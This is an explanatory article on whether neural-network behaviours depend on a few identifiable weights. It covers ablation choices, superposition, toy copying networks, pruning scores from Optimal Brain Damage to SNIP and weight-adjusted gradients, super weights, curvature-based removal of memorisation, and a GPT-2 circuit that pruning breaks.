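# Locality and finding which weights matter for a neural network's behaviour

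## What locality means and how a weight can matter

A trained neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Small networks have thousands of weights and the largest have trillions. Locality is the assumption that a given behaviour, such as naming capital cities or closing a bracket, depends on a small, identifiable part of the network. Researchers rely on this assumption when they try to explain a behaviour by examining a few weights, or to remove it by deleting them. Whether the assumption holds can vary between behaviours and between networks.

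### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, and each layer holds a set of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. In algebra, the weights between two layers form a matrix, and the layer multiplies its input vector by that matrix. (In a linear layer nothing else happens: there is no ReLU.)

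Training sets a network's weights by reducing the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly nudges every weight against its slope until the loss stops falling. A slope only describes the effect of small changes. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which may be a large change, so the slope may predict the effect poorly.

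Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is an ordinary layer of neurons that works on one token at a time; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as refining the information that the heads have brought in. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

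Deleting an attention head may have a complicated effect on the final answer, even though addition makes locality look plausible. The head's output is one term in a sum, so deleting the head removes only that term. But every later layer computes from that sum, and those layers are nonlinear.

### What "this weight matters" leaves out

The usual way to test whether part of a network matters is ablation, which means switching off a weight, a neuron or an attention head and seeing what changes. The result depends on four choices, and the claim that a weight matters can only be checked once someone has made all four.

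Which parts of a model an experiment identifies as important depends on the inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activation patching overwrites some of the model's activations with activations from a run on another prompt. If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment identifies the parts that deal with the landmark. If it is the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the experiment identifies the parts that track the language and may miss those that recall the fact. Either result holds only for the prompts in the experiment.

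Whether part of a network matters also depends on how performance is measured. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) describes removing a whole layer from a network that read handwritten digits. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on the test examples, but the network got a slightly smaller share of the test digits wrong.

A removed part also has to be replaced with some value. For a single weight this is nearly always zero. For a neuron or a head it may be zero, the part's average activation over some dataset, or its activation on a different prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the next layer simply copies it. Replacing the activation with zero gives a mean squared error of 101, compared with 1 when it is replaced with its average. The difference of 100 comes entirely from removing the constant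 10. The choice of replacement also affects results in real models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit, a subnetwork that researchers propose as the explanation of how a model does a task. The circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour, was systematically lower when the parts outside it took values from other prompts than when they took averages. The difference was clear when the experimenters ablated whole heads, but not statistically significant when they ablated single connections.

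The fourth choice is between necessity and sufficiency. Parts are necessary if removing them destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if they produce it with everything else removed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If component C fires only when A and B both do, breaking either one breaks the output, but repairing just one of them in a broken run does not restore it. If C fires when A *or* B does, repairing either one restores the output, but breaking just one has no effect, so a researcher who only breaks components one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

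Transformers do contain structures like the second gate. When researchers delete certain attention heads, other heads that had been doing little partly compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows more generally, for an idealised model, that when several parts carry the same information, each can be sufficient while none is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common practice of calling some parts *the* mechanism because changing them shifts the behaviour. Such an experiment doesn't establish that those parts are necessary or that no others would be sufficient.

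The word "sufficient" can also mislead. In patching experiments, restoring a single late neuron's value can recover the behaviour in a corrupted run, because that value already reflects all the computation before it. This is a much weaker finding than a neuron producing the behaviour with the rest of the network removed.

### Five assumptions under one name

Locality bundles together several assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

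1. *Sparse dependence*: few weights matter for the behaviour. A network that averages a thousand independent inputs fails here, because each weight does a thousandth of the work. Nothing else is wrong with it, and every weight has one clear job.
2. *Separability*: one can remove the weights for one behaviour with little harm to others. This fails when two behaviours share a step. If a single hidden neuron feeds two outputs, it is easy to find, but nobody can delete it for the sake of one output only.
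3. *Additivity*: one can judge weights one at a time, because removing several costs about the sum of what removing each would cost. Two weights in series break this. Cutting either one stops the signal, and cutting both stops the same signal, so the single costs add up to twice the true one. Redundant parts err in the other direction: each looks free to remove, and removing both is ruinous.
4. *Unit alignment*: the behaviour lines up with the units under test, such as single weights, neurons or heads. It fails when a job belongs to a combination of neurons, for instance the sum of two, and to neither neuron alone.
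5. *Uniqueness*: there is one such set of weights and not many equally good ones. Suppose twenty weights out of a million contribute equally, and the behaviour survives the loss of any two. Then 190 different sets of eighteen do the job, even though the dependence is very sparse and the costs add up perfectly.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that several of these properties do not always occur together in language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they defined the circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% for importance on at least half of the examples, and set those parts to zero. When the parts were heads and whole MLP layers, removing the circuit usually hurt the task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, so the circuits were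 not separable. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, which is much better separability. However, the neurons in a circuit made up only about 4% of the top-scoring neurons on a typical example, compared with 89% for heads and layers, so they hardly describe the task as a whole.

Li and Subramani also compared two scoring methods. For the same task, the sets of heads and layers that the two methods chose had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. This suggests that there is no single correct set, though poor scoring could produce the same disagreement even if there were one.

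The word "locality" has other established uses. Le Cun and colleagues build a "local model" of the error, meaning an approximation that holds for small changes to the trained weights. In image recognition, *Vision Transformers in Precision Agriculture* (2025) defines locality as the design principle by which each neuron in a convolutional layer connects only to a small patch of the image. Locality in this sense doesn't imply anything about how many weights a behaviour needs. Vision transformers lack this built-in restriction, although *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) reports that CutMix, which mixes training images, can lead their heads to attend mostly to nearby regions.

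Work on editing facts in language models uses "locality" in a third sense. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edit has locality if it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. For example, after a change to some other fact, the model should still name Paris as the capital of France. This resembles separability, but it concerns answers rather than weights. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) calls the same property specificity and uses "locality" for edits confined to a small subset of the parameters.

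### A copying network, rotated

Eight weights are enough to show unit alignment failing. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no ReLU, whose job is to copy $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$. Count these as two skills. The obvious solution uses the identity matrix in both layers:

$$h_1 = x_1,\qquad h_2 = x_2,\qquad y_1 = h_1,\qquad y_2 = h_2.$$

Copying $x_1$ takes one hidden neuron and two nonzero weights. Delete $h_1$ and the first skill is gone, while the second is untouched.

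Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, and undo the rotation in the second matrix:

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Substituting the first two equations into the last two gives $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, as before, so comparing only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two networks. But each hidden neuron now contributes half of $x_1$ to the first output, along with half of $x_2$, which the other neuron cancels. Deleting $h_1$ changes both outputs to $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

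If the inputs are independent with average 0 and variance 1, the mean squared errors are these:

| Deleted | Plain network: $y_1$ | Plain network: $y_2$ | Rotated network: $y_1$ | Rotated network: $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting one neuron does the same total damage in both networks, but the rotation spreads that damage over the two skills. Additivity still holds for neurons, since deleting each one does half the damage of deleting both. Separability fails only when we delete individual neurons. The quantity $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $x_1$, so removing that direction from the hidden layer wipes out the first skill and leaves the second perfect.

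The rotation need not be 45 degrees. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you apply a random linear transformation $M$ to a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) and its inverse to the weights that follow, you get an identical model. They say such a representation has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis either. But Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirms that individual coordinates do have some special significance in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate.

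A ReLU rules out most rotations because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

### Superposition

Each neuron in the rotated network mixes two things, but the network has as many neurons as things to store, and rotating back separates them completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes such cases from superposition. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". No rotation can then give each feature its own neuron, since a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other.

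To see how such storage can work at all, shrink the copying network to a single hidden neuron. Let each input be 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and set

$$h = x_1 - x_2,\qquad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h),\qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

If only $x_1$ is on, $h$ is 1 and only $y_1$ responds. If only $x_2$ is on, $h$ is −1 and only $y_2$ responds. Both are on with probability $p^2$, and then they cancel and both outputs are wrongly zero. Shi and colleagues calculate that this scheme recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each input's variance, or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. Without the ReLU, the best possible readout recovers half, however rare the inputs are. So a linear readout can fail even when the information is present.

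Deleting the hidden neuron now destroys both skills, and no change of coordinates would preserve either. Removing a single weight can still destroy one skill without the other. Without the weight from $x_2$ to $h$, the network stops copying $x_2$ but copies $x_1$ slightly better than before, because nothing interferes with $x_1$ any more.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that learned arrangements like this in training. One model had five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon, with some interference between them. Larger spaces have much more room, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The authors suspected that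 real networks use this on a large scale, but said it was very unclear how far their toy results generalise. If they do generalise, a feature will typically be spread over many neurons, and each neuron will take part in many features.

### Idle weights

Some weights have no effect on some inputs, which is a large part of the reason to hope for sparse dependence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The first occurs when a ReLU neuron's total input is negative, so it outputs zero. Its outgoing weights then multiply that zero, and its incoming weights could change somewhat without any effect.

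The second case is a matrix that responds to a direction the input lacks. A neuron with incoming weights 1 and −1 computes the difference between its two inputs, so if both inputs are 3, the total is 0. Deleting both weights leaves the total at 0, but deleting only the second raises it to 3. A search that deletes weights one at a time would therefore report both as important, even though the input has no component along the direction they form together. Partly for this reason, the 2026 method splits a matrix into simple components that need not match its individual entries.

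Some changes to a network's weights leave its output unchanged on all of the data, not just on one input. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call parameters degenerate when many different settings of them compute the same function. They list three sources: activations that never vary along some direction, directions in a layer that do not affect the output, and neurons that always switch on and off together. A linear layer is an extreme case of the third, since all its neurons are always on. The output of the eight-weight copying network depends only on the product of its two matrices. That product has four entries, so the network has four effective parameters, and the other four degrees of freedom do not affect the output. Attention heads have the same kind of degeneracy, because two of a head's matrices affect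 the output only through their product.

If you double all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias, and halve all its outgoing weights, the network behaves as before. The size of a weight is therefore not a safe measure of its importance.

### What pruning and probing need

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network, usually by setting weights to zero. Making a network smaller this way requires sparse dependence, and also additivity if the method scores weights one at a time. Le Cun and colleagues assumed additivity to keep the calculation feasible. Pruning does not require uniqueness, since any small network that works will do.

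Pruning away unwanted skills also requires that the skills be separable and that the network's units line up with them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the task would be trivial if each skill had its own neurons. In the small networks they trained on artificial puzzles, skills were often entangled, to a degree that depended on the random training seed.

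Probing tests whether a network's internals contain some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, usually by training a small classifier on the activations. Some probes instead search for a subnetwork that recovers the information. Both methods test sufficiency, meaning whether the information can be recovered from the parts under examination. Separability matters little because the aim is not to remove a skill and spare the rest. Uniqueness matters much more than it does for pruning, because if many subnetworks would pass the test, finding one is weak evidence about how the network normally computes. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. To support the stronger claim that a network uses what the probe found, they require an intervention on the feature and a measured change in behaviour.

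## Pruning by estimated cost: Optimal Brain Damage and its successors

Ablating weights one at a time requires a run over all the data for each weight, which is slow for a few thousand weights and infeasible for billions. In 1989 Le Cun and colleagues proposed instead estimating the damage from removing each weight, using derivatives computed in a pass through the training data. Many later pruning scores simplify or extend their formula.

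### The cost of deleting one weight

Le Cun and colleagues define a weight's saliency as the increase in training loss that deleting it would cause. They estimate it with a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, the loss $E$ changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

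Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for weight $i$. The second derivatives $h_{ij}$ form a matrix $H$ called the Hessian. A diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature for weight $i$, or how quickly $g_i$ changes as that weight moves. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ is how quickly $g_i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Even for a network of 2,600 weights, $H$ has about 6.8 million entries.

Three assumptions make the formula usable. The first is that training has converged to a minimum of the loss, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. The second is additivity: the off-diagonal terms are negligible, so the third sum can be dropped. The third is that the loss is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms can be dropped too. This last assumption is strong, because the quadratic approximation has to stay accurate from the weight's trained value to zero.

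Deleting a weight means $\delta w = -w$, so what remains is

$$s = \tfrac12\,h\,w^2.$$

Suppose one weight is 2 and has a curvature of 0.01, while another is 0.5 and has a curvature of 1. Deleting the first raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 0.01 × 2² = 0.02, and deleting the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. Pruning by size would remove the second weight, even though this raises the loss about six times as much.

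Rescaling a ReLU neuron also leaves the score unchanged, although it changes the sizes of the weights. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones quadruples $w^2$ for an incoming weight but divides $h$ by four, so $s$ stays the same.

Computing the diagonal of $H$ takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrain, and repeat.

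Le Cun and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage on a network that read handwritten and printed digits. The network had about 100,000 connections, but many of them shared a weight, so there were only 2,578 separate weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised the loss so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The summed saliencies predicted the loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the true loss rose above the prediction, because interactions between weights matter more as deletions accumulate, and higher-order terms matter more once larger weights are deleted.

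With retraining, Optimal Brain Damage could delete about 1,500 weights (60%) with almost no change in performance on the training or test digits. This shows that a smaller network can do the task, but it tells us less about the original network, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones. The deleted weights may have mattered in the original network, so only the 30% figure, obtained without retraining, tests the cost estimate itself.

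### When deletions interact

If two weights each equal 1 and have a curvature of 1, deleting either one alone raises the loss by 0.5. If these increases were additive, deleting both would raise the loss by 1. With an off-diagonal Hessian entry of $c$, the true increase is ½(1 + 1 + 2$c$) = 1 + $c$.

| Off-diagonal entry $c$ | Delete one | Delete both, by adding | Delete both, true cost | Delete one and adjust the other |
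|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| +0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

So adding up the increases in loss from deleting each weight alone can overstate the effect of deleting both tenfold or understate it by almost half. For example, if a linear neuron has two inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error, then $c$ is the correlation between the inputs. At −0.9, the inputs nearly cancel, so deleting both weights raises the loss only a little. Deleting just one raises it more, because the other input is no longer cancelled. At +0.9, the inputs are nearly duplicates, so deleting both weights removes almost twice as much signal as deleting one. Because the error is squared, the loss rises almost four times as much.

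Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the off-diagonal terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, asks how much the loss must rise if weight $q$ goes to zero and all the other weights may shift to compensate. The answer uses the inverse of the Hessian:

$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},\qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,$$

where $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The first formula scores the weight and the second gives the adjustment to every weight. If $H$ happens to be diagonal, the score reduces to ½$hw^2$ and nothing else moves.

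These formulas give the last column of the table. When the inputs are near-duplicates, deleting one weight and raising the other from 1 to 1.9 increases the loss by 0.095. When the inputs nearly cancel, the remaining weight should shrink from 1 to 0.1, and the loss increases by the same amount. In both cases one weight was almost dispensable, although the diagonal score predicted that deleting it would increase the loss by 0.5.

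Hassibi and Stork found interactions of this kind in every network they examined, and many off-diagonal entries were about as large as the diagonal ones. Their clearest test used a nine-weight network that computed XOR (its output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). They trained it from several starting points and used each of three methods to delete one weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted a weight that the network did not need. Pruning by size and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted the wrong one, and in the case shown in the paper, retraining could not then bring the error back to zero.

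On three small benchmark puzzles, their method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 respectively, with no loss of accuracy. They also pruned a version of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell by about a tenth.

The obstacle is the size of the inverse Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The method also deletes one weight at a time and then recalculates, so it does not search for the best set of weights to delete.

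### Pruning by size and the lottery ticket

Magnitude pruning uses the score $s = |w|$ and deletes the smallest weights. Hassibi and Stork observe that this assumes the loss has equal curvature for every weight and that weights don't interact. They thought it wishful to expect retraining to repair the resulting mistakes. But magnitude pruning became the standard method after 2015, when it produced extremely sparse image networks with no loss of accuracy. Large networks presumably have enough redundancy for retraining to work, which a nine-weight network lacks.

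It is also the method behind the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can train alone to the same accuracy in no more steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and find it as follows:

1. Initialise a network at random and save the starting values.
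2. Train it.
3. Delete a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, smallest first.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values, and go back to step 2.

In a digit-reading network with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy fell below the full network's only once pruning left about 3% of the weights. In several small image networks, the tickets were at most 10–20% of the full network's size.

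The control experiment kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. These networks learned more slowly than the full one, and in the digit-recognition network accuracy already dropped with 21% of the weights remaining. So the mask depends on the starting values as well as the task. A winning ticket also has to be trained before it does anything, so it is evidence that a small set of weights can support a task, but not that the fully trained network relied only on those weights.

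Masks from this procedure can still reveal something about the data. In *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge*, Pellegrini and Biroli trained a fully connected network on 1.2 million photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, then pruned 30% of the remaining weights per round. Before pruning, every neuron in the first layer received every pixel, and nothing in the design indicated which pixels were neighbours. After pruning, the neurons with the most remaining connections were connected to small patches of adjacent pixels, and similar patches appeared at different places in the image. These local receptive fields are the image-recognition kind of locality, which convolutional networks have by design. The patches disappeared when Pellegrini and Biroli used less training data.

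Iterative magnitude pruning selects weights only by their size, yet it leaves first-layer neurons connected to small patches of neighbouring pixels. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the edges in photographs, which are non-Gaussian, meaning that averages and pairwise correlations between pixels cannot describe them. When they searched the photographs for the most non-Gaussian combinations of pixels, many of the results were small patches, whereas a method that used only pairwise correlations returned waves spread over the whole image. They propose that each round of pruning makes the first-layer neurons' weighted sums of inputs less Gaussian, which favours patches, and that the next round sharpens those patches.

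To test this, they built artificial images with the same averages and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no further structure, and so no sharp edges. Pruning a network trained on these images left diffuse masks without patches. They also found that, on average, removing the weights about to be pruned in each round would make a neuron's total less Gaussian, while removing weights that survived longer would make it more Gaussian until the round in which they were pruned. This supports the proposal well for shallow networks on small images, the only setting they examined. Proving that pruning picks the best weights for this purpose would require comparing every possible choice, which is infeasible.

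### Scores from the first derivative

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune a network before training it. At that point there is no minimum, so the slopes are large and the first term of the Taylor series is the useful one. They attach a switch $c_j$ to each weight, so that the network uses $c_jw_j$, with $c_j = 1$ for "present" and 0 for "deleted". Flipping each switch in turn would take one run over the data per weight. They let the switches vary continuously instead and take the derivative at $c_j = 1$. By the chain rule this is the weight times its slope, and a single forward and backward pass gives it for every weight at once. Their score is the absolute value, divided by the total so that all the scores sum to 1:

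$$s_j = \frac{|w_j\,g_j|}{\sum_k |w_k\,g_k|}.$$

The method keeps the highest-scoring weights and trains only those. A single batch of about 100 images was enough to choose them, and the sparse networks reached virtually the same accuracy as full ones on three image benchmarks. The score depends on those images and on the loss, so the method can select different weights when given different data.

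This score can be useful on a trained network if it is computed on a particular group of examples. Optimal Brain Damage drops the gradient because it vanishes once the network is trained, but this is true only of the gradient of the full training loss, which is an average over all the examples. The gradient on one group can be far from zero if the gradients on the other groups cancel it.

Suppose a single weight is used on two equal halves of the data, with a loss of ½($w$ − 3)² on the first half and ½($w$ − 1)² on the second. Training settles at $w$ = 2, where the slope is −1 on the first half and +1 on the second, averaging 0. The first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting the weight is $-wg$, which gives +2 for the first half and −2 for the second. The true changes are +4 and 0. Each estimate is too low by 2, the value of the omitted second-order term ½$hw^2$, but the difference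 between the halves is correct. A researcher who wants to know which weights serve one narrow behaviour needs just this difference. Taking the absolute value, as SNIP does, discards the sign, so both halves get a score of 2 even though deleting the weight raises the loss only on the first.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies the SNIP score to trained image networks to extract the circuit for a single feature. Other researchers have applied the score to harmful responses in language models.

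Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, keep the sign and use $-wg$. They show that this measures the effect of changing a weight by a small percentage rather than a small amount. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, setting about 1,500 of the extreme-scoring weights to zero (one in two million) brought accuracy close to zero on most of their tests of coding, arithmetic and common sense. Two larger models collapsed in the same way after up to two weights per million were removed. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by slope alone, did far less damage.

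A high score predicts that deleting a weight will raise the loss, and a strongly negative score predicts that deleting it will lower the loss. But deleting the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. The prediction holds for small percentage changes, whereas deletion changes each weight by 100%, and these deletions removed over a thousand weights at once. The score is therefore good for locating fragile weights but is a poor predictor of how deleting them will change the loss.

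### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to write text. Deleting it raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a value of 10 is as bad as guessing among 10 equally likely tokens at every step. According to Apple's summary of the work, *The Super Weight*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model has one such weight, and deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, barely affects its output.

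Super weights sit in the last matrix of an MLP layer, usually early in the network. The researchers find them by running one prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of that matrix contain a huge spike. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's row and column. The output spike persists in the residual stream through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, it lowers the probability of common function words such as "the", which the model produces far too often without the super weight.

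The location of the spikes also suggests why a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In Le Cun and colleagues' formulas, the curvature for a weight is proportional to the square of its input activation. A weight that receives a very large activation should therefore have a high $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ even if it is not among the largest weights.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions with the published locations, and all five models broke:

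| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |

Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in each of five further models and found no measurable effect, which they take as a sign that super weights are not universal. The test cannot show that these models have no super weights, because choosing weights by size is known to miss them. Wesel (2025) provides better evidence in *Language models are getting harder to kill*. He looked for activation spikes in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. All of the models had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he deleted the weights that caused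 them.

Super weights are a sparse dependence, but they don't help researchers explain how one behaviour differs from another, because nearly everything the model does depends on them. Their importance also doesn't make them good weights to train when teaching the model something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this control only once.

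### Cheap on average

Optimal Brain Damage removes weights whose deletion would raise the average loss over the training data only slightly. Such a weight may still matter a great deal for a few examples, as the weights behind verbatim memorisation do.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can spoil exact recall. Each memorised example has its own direction of sharp curvature. If each of a thousand examples has a direction whose curvature is 100 for that example and 0 for the rest, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1, keeps an average of 1. So when curvature is averaged over the data, memorisation lies in the flat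 directions and shared skills in the curved ones.

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute. Merullo and colleagues approximate it for one weight matrix at a time with a method called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices. One records which activations entering the weight matrix tend to occur together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its output. Each pair of principal directions, one from each of these matrices, defines a simple component of the weight matrix. Each direction has an eigenvalue that measures its strength, and the product of the pair's eigenvalues estimates the component's curvature. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and delete the rest. Unlike the 1989 score, this ranking does not depend on how large each component is in the trained matrix.

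They did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B and tested the model on passages it had previously recited word for word. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on text from the training data, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on famous historical quotations. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A rival method, which learns a mask from examples of memorised text, did nearly as well on the training text (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations exactly. Reducing the matrices by singular value decomposition, a standard method that uses no information about the loss, brought the figures to 3.0% and 17.5% at similar perplexity, so curvature isn't the whole explanation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations, with 27.7% recited exactly against 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

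Other abilities suffered to very different degrees. The figures below are accuracies as a share of the unedited model's.

| Kind of task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edited model also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on naming countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised its sums or calculates them with narrowly used components.

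This is partial separability between directions in the matrices, not between single weights. It also shows a risk of pruning by average increase in loss: a 20% rise in perplexity looks mild, even when the model has lost a quarter or more of its arithmetic ability.

### An intact circuit that gives the wrong answer

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, checked what pruning does to a circuit that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed this to 26 of the heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the name they attend to into the answer.

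Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them at random or by the size of their weights, and did not retrain. The intact model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 94.8% of 300 sentences. The table shows four of the twelve pruned versions.

| Parts removed (30%) | Right name preferred | Perplexity (intact model: 11.5) |
|---|---|---|
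| Neurons, smallest first | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| Heads, smallest first | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model in the first row is reliably wrong, even though all 26 heads of its circuit remain, with their weights unchanged. The name movers still copy names, but they now attend to "John". One of the main name movers puts 60% of its attention on the wrong name and 12% on the right one. The name movers' combined contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from +3.6 to −1.1.

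This model has a lower perplexity than the one that lost random heads, although it does worse on the names. Its perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the intact model's, which shows that the model is damaged but not that this particular behaviour has reversed. Checking that the circuit's heads are still present would reveal no problem.

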